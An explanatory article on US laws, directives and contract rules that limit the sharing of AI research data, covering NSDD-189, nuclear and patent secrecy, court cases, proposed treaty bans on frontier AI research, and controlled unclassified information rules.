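# Government controls on the sharing of AI research data

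## What AI research data is and why it is open by default

Government controls on the sharing of AI research data are the laws, orders, contract terms and requests that a state uses to limit who may see the material used in artificial intelligence research or its results. Some forbid disclosure outright. Others require a licence before information reaches a foreign national, or invite researchers to show officials a manuscript before they publish it. In the United States, these controls are all exceptions to a general rule of openness, which took its present form in 1985 after a Cold War argument about what the Soviet Union was learning from American universities.

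AI research data is a wide term. It takes in five kinds of material, and AlphaFold, a system from Google's laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, supplies an example of each:

- Training datasets are the examples from which a model learns. AlphaFold 2, the version of 2020, learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories all over the world contribute.
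- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's weights online in 2021.
- Code and methods are the programs and the recipe. DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 and described its design in a paper in *Nature*.
- Test prompts and results are the problems researchers set a model and the scores it gets. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, gave entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes were not yet public, then scored the predictions.
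- Findings are what people learn about an AI system or by means of one. AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, public since 2022, are findings of this sort.

The five kinds can be released separately. DeepMind published its AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. It released the code six months later, and gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. So a rule that restricts weights may still let anyone with enough computing power use the published method to train their own model, and a rule that restricts training data may not affect models already trained on it. Governments have begun to worry about training data too. In its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House warned that foreign actors could use Americans' sensitive data "to train certain AI capabilities".

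### Why control is hard

All of this material is information, and copying a file costs almost nothing. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not remove the copies on private disks. Deliberate publication is also hard to reverse. A government can change the rules for future papers but can't recall published ones, which is why so many controls operate before release.

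The difficulty varies across the five kinds. People can share a finding in conversation, but the weights of a large model are a bulky file. A company can keep control of the weights by storing them on its own servers and selling only the model's answers, as long as its security holds.

Much of this was known before AI research was valuable enough to steal. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel observed that secrets leak through many parallel channels, some outside American jurisdiction, and that universities lack the means to monitor the movement of information or people. It added that, in practice, whatever is available in the United States is also available abroad.

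### The Corson panel

The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, sponsored that panel along with several scientific societies and foundations. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it. Officials in the Reagan administration said the Soviet military was benefiting from scientific papers and meetings, and called for tighter controls on them. The panel had to judge whether the claim was true and what to do about it.

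The panel found a substantial transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union, much of it of direct military use, and a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. Its worry about campuses was "know-how", the practical skill a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time, which published papers don't convey. The panel weighed the small gain from controls against their drawbacks, which were slower science, slower innovation, and fewer trained engineers, and preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

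The panel sorted university research into three categories. The largest by far was research for which the benefits of total openness outweighed any near-term military benefit to the Soviet Union, and the panel wanted no restrictions on it. The second was research that clearly called for classification, the formal marking of government information as secret. The third was a small "gray area" where limited restrictions might be right. The panel's example was work on large-scale integrated circuits, where university research overlapped with manufacturing technique.

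Research left the open category only if the technology met four criteria. It had to be developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have identifiable direct military uses, or be dual-use (useful for both civil and military purposes) and involve production techniques. Transferring it had to be likely to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

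These criteria are still a fairly good way to think about AI. Much AI research goes from paper to product in months, so it easily meets the test of speed, but the test of sole source is much harder to meet. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, a ban on releasing equally capable American models would have kept little from anybody.

The panel proposed handling the gray area through contract terms, and it limited how restrictive those terms could be. A grant agreement could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on the project, though not from the building or from classes. It could also require researchers to send a manuscript to the funding agency at the same time as to the publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to request changes, but it could not order them, and the university kept the right to publish.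 The panel wanted the government to keep a running count of every such restriction. It also advised against dealing with gray areas in government-funded university work through the two main sets of export rules, the Commerce Department's for dual-use items (the EAR) and the State Department's for military ones (the ITAR).

### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan responded three years later with a directive dated 21 September 1985, which the White House (1985) announced six days afterwards. Its formal title is *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), but officials and universities call it NSDD-189. Its policy section is a single paragraph.

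The directive protects "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, where people ordinarily withhold results for commercial or security reasons. Research qualifies based on whether such results are customarily shared, regardless of how dangerous they might be.

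The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the government controls it through classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically after that. Most universities will not take on classified work, as the Corson panel noted, and a decision before the award lets them decline it. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research of this kind, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

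On its face, this is more liberal than what the panel asked for, because it leaves no gray area between classified and unrestricted for federally funded fundamental research. A grant could require a 60-day manuscript review only if a statute authorized it.

The exception for statutes is large. Those already in force in 1985 included the export control laws, the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear weapons information and the Invention Secrecy Act for patent applications, and Congress can always pass more. Scientists were still pleased with the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a comment in *Physics Today* that November, called it a milestone but acknowledged that its value would depend on how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more cautious and pointed to a loophole in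 the directive and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers.

For AI, the more important limit is probably the definition of fundamental research. A training method that a university group develops on a federal grant and intends to publish qualifies, but the same method kept as a trade secret by a company does not. The company's work usually has no federal grant either, so NSDD-189 gives the leading AI companies very little protection. They have to rely on the constitutional protection of speech and any exemptions in the export rules. The EAR contain one modelled on the directive. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that technology arising from fundamental research falls outside the dual-use controls if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The exemption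 also covers "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States.

### Whether the directive still stands

The directive is still in effect, as far as the public record shows. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises universities, called it "still-current" in March 2026, and no later rescission is publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes its principles as largely governing federal research policy, alongside a newer requirement that agencies make the publications they fund and the supporting data free to the public without delay. Earlier administrations of both parties had built on the directive. The Federation of American Scientists reported a 2010 Pentagon memorandum in which Under Secretary Ashton Carter called classification the "only appropriate mechanism" of control. The White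 House (2021) used the directive's definition in NSPM-33, President Trump's memorandum on protecting research from foreign interference. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2024 that the principles remained valid.

Two developments put pressure on this openness. One is the growth of "controlled unclassified information", a category between secret and public that the National Academies have described as blurring the lines for fundamental research. The other is "research security" policy, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, mostly regulates researchers' relationships rather than their results. It requires researchers to disclose foreign ties, stay out of certain foreign talent programmes and take training.

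In 2026 the rules on research partners became much stricter. The Pentagon's awards for fundamental research now prohibit collaboration with any entity on a US government restricted list, according to *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on China. The NSF also proposed limits, but has since dropped some of its most controversial ideas. McKenzie (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that research organisations still expect the proposal to complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

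The committee had argued for such rules in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report. Its staff counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese collaborators. Just over half had partners tied to China's defence research and industrial base. The committee rejected the view, which it attributed to some in the Pentagon, that unclassified fundamental research should simply stay open, judging that such openness "enables exploitation and targeting by China".

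The count shows that the collaborations were common, but not how much China gained from them beyond what it could have read in the published papers. One would need to know that to overturn the Corson panel's judgement. The committee has better evidence about know-how. It cites a Chinese government document that credits a 12-year partnership with an American professor for helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. That is close to what the panel feared in 1982, and China is far better placed to use such help than the Soviet Union was.

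Whether a ban on partners is compatible with NSDD-189 is less clear than either side tends to suggest. Researchers under the new Pentagon terms can still publish everything. But the directive rules out restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified fundamental research as well as on its reporting, and a clause about whom researchers may work with looks like a restriction on conduct. Congress has given part of the Pentagon's policy a basis in statute. According to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a section of the 2026 defence act continues a bar on funding where an individual receives support from an entity on one Pentagon list, whereas the Pentagon's policy covers every restricted list. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has a bill that would write the wider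 rule into law, and the committee wants it to apply to all federal agencies.

### Three families of control and four questions

A government can restrict AI research data through three kinds of control. Controlled-information schemes apply to the information itself and limit its disclosure to authorised people, through classification or milder handling rules. Export controls depend on the recipient and require permission before certain information, software or data goes to a foreign country or foreign person. In voluntary screening, a government, journal or other body reviews the data before release, but the researcher may lawfully refuse the review.

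The same activity can fall into different families depending on who can insist on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) lists scrutiny by publishers and mandatory review by funding agencies as separate options, though in both cases somebody reads a manuscript and looks for danger. To compare controls it therefore helps to ask the same four questions of each:

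1. Who is bound, and by what trigger? A duty may begin with a federal grant, a letter from an official, the nationality of a colleague, or the mere existence of the information.
2. What is covered? A rule may reach some of the five kinds of data and miss the rest.
3. How is it enforced? The means run from prison to the loss of a grant to nothing at all.
4. What does it cost research? Delay and paperwork are easy to see. Work that nobody starts is not.

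NSDD-189 is unusual in that it binds federal agencies rather than researchers. It applies when federal money funds fundamental research, and it covers the information that research generates. On a natural reading, this includes datasets and code as well as papers, though nobody in 1985 was thinking of model weights. The directive sets no penalty for a breach and gives researchers no procedure for complaining of one, so its force depends on the agencies and on how far the White House holds them to it. The drawback is a security risk, because the government has agreed in advance to tolerate whatever rivals learn from the open literature.

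## Secrecy by law: nuclear data, patent secrecy orders and proposals for AI research

NSDD-189 makes an exception for statutes, so the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act still apply. Both can bar people from disclosing information even if they have never received government funding. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers who fear superintelligent AI cited both as precedents for restricting AI research.

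### Nuclear information that is born secret

Government information is ordinarily classified only after an official decides that disclosing it would harm national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 removed that step for nuclear weapons by creating a category called Restricted Data. Lawyers call information that fits the definition "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it.

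The definition covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that it makes no difference who produced the data. A university physicist could create Restricted Data without a grant or a security clearance. Unlike the export rules, the Act has no exemption for fundamental research.

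In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act to allow a civilian nuclear industry. Companies could now see some of the data, and the test for declassification became whether release would pose an "undue risk". The government has since released a good deal of data. According to Mark and Scher, physicists could readily have worked out much of it for themselves.

Anyone who communicates nuclear Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation commits a crime. The government can prosecute, or ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance, but it rarely does either. A trial may force officials to confirm the secret or reveal others, so they tend to deal with leaks through internal discipline. When they do prosecute, they usually prefer to use the Espionage Act. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government charged with espionage in 2008 for passing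 documents to Israel, even though some of them contained Restricted Data.

### Patent secrecy orders

The process under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 begins when an inventor applies for a patent. The patent office screens applications and refers the sensitive ones to defence agencies. According to the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents "must issue a secrecy order" if the head of an agency decides that publishing the application or granting the patent would be detrimental to national security. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

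This applies even to an invention that a private person made and wholly owns. According to *Invention Secrecy*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the law, the mildest orders prohibit export but allow other disclosure for legitimate business purposes. The strictest amount to classification, requiring secure storage and prohibiting all disclosure.

About 6,500 patent secrecy orders are in force. The total was 6,471 at the end of September 2024, according to patent office statistics in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Steve Hansen, a patent attorney, gave a figure of 6,543 in the February 2026 video *Your patent sucks*. New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of those 356. Most orders concern inventions in which the government already has a stake. The rest, called "John Doe" orders,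 apply to private inventors. There were no new ones in fiscal 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in fiscal 2025.

An inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Orders last a year, but the government can renew them indefinitely. The inventor can petition the patent office and then appeal within the executive branch, though according to Hansen no court will lift the order. A court can award compensation, but the inventor has to prove the value of an invention that never reached the market. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 over a secrecy order and settled the following year for $63,000.

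The Act applies only to patent applications, which severely limits its reach over AI research. It can cover a training method or chip design that a company wants to patent, but not if the company keeps it as a trade secret or a researcher posts it online before applying. It hardly applies to datasets, weights or test results. Nobody outside government can tell whether any current order concerns AI, because the statistics sort orders by agency and type, not by technology. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria either.

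### The Progressive case

Only one court has directly considered whether born secrecy is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance. Morland had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified writings and interviews, and wanted to show how little the secrecy protected.

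The government told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data. In March it asked a federal district court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction.

A government ban on speech before it is published is called a prior restraint. American courts treat it as more serious than punishment afterwards, because the public never hears what the speaker had to say, and they presume it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court established this presumption in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931 and applied it in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Although the documents were classified, the government still had to justify an injunction, and it failed. Mark and Scher take from that case the test of whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate,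 and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. This standard is less settled than it sounds, because the words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined.

Warren decided that the Morland article met it. According to Mark and Scher, the judge reasoned that free speech could not extend to information destructive enough to end free speech and life.

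*The Progressive* appealed. Meanwhile, other people were reconstructing the same design, and in September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. An injunction against one magazine was now pointless, so the government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

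The government won in the district court, but the secret became public about six months later. No appeals court ruled on the case, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges. Born secrecy is still the law, but nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would uphold it. Patent secrecy has been tested even less. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders might be particularly vulnerable as prior restraints, but found no sign that anyone had challenged one on that ground.

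### Bernstein and source code

Another difficulty is that much AI research is code, which can both explain an idea to a reader and make a machine do something. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that did both. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and told Bernstein to get a licence before publishing Snuffle. He sued, arguing that the requirement prevented a researcher from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences.

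The district court agreed in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld that decision in 1999, but its ruling did not cover object code, the translation that a machine runs. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. Mark and Scher find that courts have since mostly upheld rules aimed at a program's function.

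They conclude that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are closer to object code. No court has ruled on this. If they are right, the material with the strongest legal protection is also the hardest to contain, because weights are easier to secure than a paper or a page of code.

### The case for restricting AI research

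Most of the proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The most complete is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that a halt to AI progress would fail without such restrictions.

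The argument for restricting AI research is that better algorithms would make a cap on computing power harder to enforce. AI systems improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. Governments could cap computing power because they can find and count large collections of AI chips. But if research continued, the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability would keep falling, by a factor of about three a year by one estimate. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, until consumer computers were powerful enough to reach that level. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. A method outside today's deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

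There is good evidence that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours of chip time for training, on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips, and its model performed comparably or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but Meta used eleven times as many hours, so the figures would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

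Whether that justifies stopping research depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. The proposal treats a 10% chance of human extinction as sufficient reason to halt. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller can accept all its claims about algorithms and still reject the ban.

The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts four kinds of research:

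- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computing power it needs;
- methods of training across scattered machines, outside monitored facilities;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor and make available for review, and prohibited research, which they would have to prevent. Member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would set penalties severe enough to deter it. There is also a suggestion, in a footnote, to explore whether deliberately pursuing superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general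 abilities.

That boundary looks hard to maintain, because a chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model on molecules may have found one that works for any model. The draft provides secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, similar to the Department of Energy's procedures for handling nuclear secrets. It leaves the exact definitions to the international body.

### Legal obstacles in the United States

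Mark and Scher, one of whom also helped write the draft treaty, asked what would happen if the US government classified AI research the way it classifies nuclear data. They think classification is sound policy but expect it to face serious difficulty in court. Academic research has strong constitutional protection, and commercial research probably has some. An order forbidding publication would be what they call a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

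The government could point to actual explosions to show the danger of the hydrogen bomb. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. A court would probably reject a general claim that algorithmic progress is dangerous, but it might uphold an order against a specific, demonstrably dangerous result. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

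The executive branch also lacks the power to act alone. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute. Mark and Scher looked for existing authority to classify AI research and found none. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for AI reporting rules, but the purpose of that law is to secure supplies rather than suppress information.

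Even with a new law, ordinary rulemaking would be slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60 days or more, and review of the final rule another 90 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive much of this process. Without a full comment period, researchers could lose the chance to tell an agency that its definition of dangerous research is too broad.

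### Reviewing papers and finding violators

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help governments know whether a ban was working. Eight, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and sting operations, would help to uncover or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five to the use of known chips, and three to stopping the spread of capable models and methods.

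Scher includes pre-publication review among the mechanisms for declared organisations. Researchers whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden area would submit their results to the authorities, who would check them before release, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. Computer scientists would have to change their habits, because many develop code in public repositories, where there is no single moment of publication to review. Scher ranks the mechanisms in each group by priority, and this one is eighth of twelve, well below automated inspection of code and resident auditors.

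The low ranking makes sense because pre-publication review works only on people who intend to publish and are willing to submit their work for review. It could slow the spread of a method from a university or a law-abiding company, but it cannot detect a group that keeps its results secret.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best available estimate of how easily such a group could work unnoticed. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, that Meta and DeepSeek used in leading open models. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate how much computation its experiments took and the capacity of the hardware. About half needed no more than eight H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre AI chip of recent years. The inventors of the transformer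 used a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

The draft treaty allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Half the innovations in Barnett's sample could therefore have been developed on unmonitored chips, at a cost of about $250,000 in 2025 prices. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". The proposal notes that the limit might have to fall to eight, but that would change little because so many of the experiments used less computing power than eight H100s provide.

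Barnett's estimate calls for some caution because it counts only experiments that appeared in successful papers, which omits failed attempts and the work of closed companies such as OpenAI. It also leaves out post-training, which has become a large source of progress. But researchers short of chips would probably economise, so the true minimum could be lower than what people used.

The trend is more encouraging for enforcement, because the hardware used to develop new innovations roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors could check the training code on every big monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods, which Scher considers one of the most valuable checks.

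Inspectors could monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and speculates that making the work a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Some reduction seems likely, because most researchers want a salary, colleagues and a publication record, and a ban would take these away.

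Scher regards a hostile state with a secret data centre as the hardest problem. It would get worse if AI systems took over the research. A secret project would then need only chips, and intelligence services would have no rare experts to interview or recruit.

The nuclear comparison is weakest here. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Mark and Scher suggest that born secrecy may be part of the reason. But a would-be bomb maker also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is rare and difficult to make. Early AI experiments by a small research group require nothing as scarce, so limiting them would depend far more on a ban on disclosure than limiting the spread of the bomb did.

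### Repression and the cost to research

Enforcing such a ban would mean monitoring researchers' jobs, devices and manuscripts. Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying them badly. The treaty's drafters reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and sees no third option, but it is much less persuasive to anyone who thinks that licensing the most powerful models, or guarding their weights, would remove most of the danger without restricting what scientists may teach.

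Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, and suggest that governments that want to restrict domestic research could start with its publication and funding. In the United States, restricting funding is easier than restricting publication, because an agency that declines to fund a project does not prohibit anyone's speech.

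## Controlled unclassified information in government-funded AI research

Agencies can also attach conditions to the research they fund. One of the most demanding is a requirement to treat a project's data as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. It includes census answers and much engineering data with military uses.

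President Obama created the category of controlled unclassified information in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556. Until then agencies had used their own markings for sensitive papers, which the order called an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". According to JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), the order does not mention research security. The National Archives runs the scheme and keeps a public registry of categories under 18 headings, including defence, export control and immigration. The detailed rule, 32 CFR part 2002, followed in 2016.

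### What counts as CUI

Each category in the CUI registry has to rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so an official cannot make a document CUI just because it seems sensitive. If that source prescribes how to handle the information, its instructions apply, and the information is "CUI Specified". All other CUI is "CUI Basic" and gets a standard set of protections.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) covers information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf. Data in a university's own systems is not CUI if the university neither received it from an agency nor produced it for one. Similarly, a company that discovers a dangerous training method at its own expense has not created CUI. Nuclear Restricted Data, by contrast, is classified no matter who produces it.

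A private laboratory has to follow the CUI rule only if an agency writes that duty into a contract or similar agreement, and only for work the agreement covers. JASON noted that the CUI safeguards would not apply to identical work in the same laboratory if a nonprofit paid for it.

AI research is most likely to involve CUI when an agency supplies the data. Suppose the Navy gives a university team sonar recordings to train a model that recognises submarines. The recordings could well be CUI, in which case the contract would require the team to protect them. It is less clear whether the model's weights would be CUI, because the 2016 rule does not mention them. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a careful laboratory would protect the weights as well unless the Navy agreed to release them.

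### What a laboratory must do

Anyone who holds CUI must keep it in a controlled space where outsiders can't see it or overhear people discussing it. Printers and scanners must not retain data, and deletion must be irreversible. Computers that store, process or transmit CUI must meet SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version in force for defence contracts when JASON reported had 110 requirements, including multi-factor login, encryption and logs of user activity. NIST reorganised these into 97 in May 2024, but the Pentagon told its contractors to keep using the older version. The standard now also applies to some data that isn't CUI, such as the human genomic data that the National Institutes of Health shares with researchers.

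The computing requirements are probably the hardest for an AI group to meet. The whole training process has to run on a compliant system, and a university cluster built for open use by many departments is unlikely to qualify without a separate, locked-down section.

The Pentagon long let contractors vouch for their own compliance, but its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme now requires more proof. The programme rule took effect in December 2024 and the matching contract rule on 10 November 2025. Level 1 of CMMC sets 15 basic requirements for routine contract information. Level 2 applies the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 to CUI. Level 3 adds 24 more for the most sensitive programmes.

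During the first year, most Level 2 contractors could still assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, the 2025 rule generally requires a certificate from an outside assessor for contracts that call for Level 2. Level 3 requirements follow a year later, and the rule applies in full from November 2028.

The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 certificate, which lasts three years, would cost a small organisation about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures include the assessment and yearly affirmations but not the security itself, because the Pentagon reasoned that defence contractors with CUI have had to meet the standard since 2017. For a laboratory taking its first such contract, the security is likely to cost far more than the certificate.

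CMMC applies to contracts, not grants, so it does not affect most academic AI research. In its response to comments on the programme rule, the Pentagon also accepted that fundamental research intended for publication is not CUI, although other information that a university handles under the same contract may be.

JASON described a breach of CUI terms as a breach of contract, with limited recourse unless another law supplied a penalty. One such law is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in October 2024 to settle allegations that it had not met security requirements in Pentagon and NASA contracts. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in September 2025, after the Justice Department alleged that a cybersecurity laboratory had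 gone without antivirus software and that Georgia Tech had reported a false security score. The case settled before any court ruled on Georgia Tech's argument that the work was fundamental research and needed no such protection.

### Can CUI apply to discoveries?

The NSF rarely gives researchers sensitive technical data, so its problem was different. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress had directed it to identify and protect certain kinds of research, particularly work involving CUI. The NSF asked the JASON advisory group whether the CUI system could protect sensitive but unclassified research at universities. JASON, which in 2019 had advised against new CUI categories for fundamental research, reached much the same conclusion and called CUI "a rather blunt and ineffective tool" for research security in general.

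JASON found no clear duty for the NSF to control research under the CUI rule, but warned that it had no legal expertise. The rule is mostly written for agencies sharing information they already have, whereas in fundamental research the information does not exist until someone discovers it. Whether the NSF has to put CUI terms in an award may therefore depend on who owns the discovery and whether such terms can cover information the government never held.

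NSF awards generally leave patents and copyright with the researcher and give the government only a licence to use the results. That makes it hard to argue that a grantee produced the results on the government's behalf. The text of the rule is ambiguous, because its definition of CUI implies that an outside body can create CUI for an agency, but other passages describe information passing only from the government to outside bodies.

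The NSF's power to create a new CUI category is also uncertain. The NSF would need authority from a law, regulation or government-wide policy. JASON thought the NSF's founding statute, which lets it set the security requirements it deems necessary, might be enough. But CUI rests on an executive order, and an executive order cannot regulate private property, so the NSF might have to replace its grants with contracts. It would also have to issue a regulation after public notice and comment. The definition of sensitive research could be obsolete by the time the regulation took effect, because the field moves fast, and the NSF would then need more time to remove the definition.

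Even a valid CUI category might not help much. CUI Basic was not designed to keep information from hostile states, and the rule lets agencies share it with foreign entities, even without a formal agreement if sharing serves the agency's mission. The registry also did not help the NSF decide which technologies to worry about. The closest match was export-controlled information, but JASON observed that export lists mostly describe mature products with particular features, whereas the uses of fundamental research are still guesses.

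I think the ownership problem is the most important of these for AI.

A university usually owns the datasets and models it produces under an ordinary grant, so the government would have trouble designating them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), no matter how capable a model is.

### JASON's alternative and the cost of controls

JASON preferred to put any restrictions in the terms of individual awards, which the NSF can fit to each project and amend as the science changes. Most projects would need no restrictions, but for a few sensitive ones the NSF could narrow the scope of the work, ask for more frequent reports, or require better training and computer security. None of these steps limits publication, so the work would still count as fundamental research.

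An even smaller number of highly sensitive projects might need controls on who takes part, or official approval before researchers publish, speak at a conference or post data and software. The approval rule would greatly affect AI research, where groups often release code and datasets with their papers. The NSF could also decline to fund such a project or refer it to the Pentagon.

The group wanted the NSF to judge individual projects rather than whole fields, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. A project is sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". The group also wanted the NSF to consider how close the work is to a practical use and whether the United States is ahead. Controls make the most sense when the country has a definite lead. If rivals are about even, the burden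 may only slow American researchers down. Requiring a lead is a looser version of the Corson panel's sole-source test, and AI research would often fail it for the same reason.

The side effect that worried JASON most was losing the fundamental research exemption from export rules. Researchers give up this exemption if they accept any limit on access or publication. If the subject is on an export control list, a seminar attended by a foreign student could then count as a deemed export, and holding the seminar without a licence could be a crime.

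According to the University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, a sponsor may briefly review a manuscript to protect a patent or remove its own proprietary information. If the sponsor can also withhold the results, the research no longer qualifies as fundamental. The university therefore may not accept awards that restrict publication or the participation of foreign nationals, and it forbids employees to accept such terms in side agreements.

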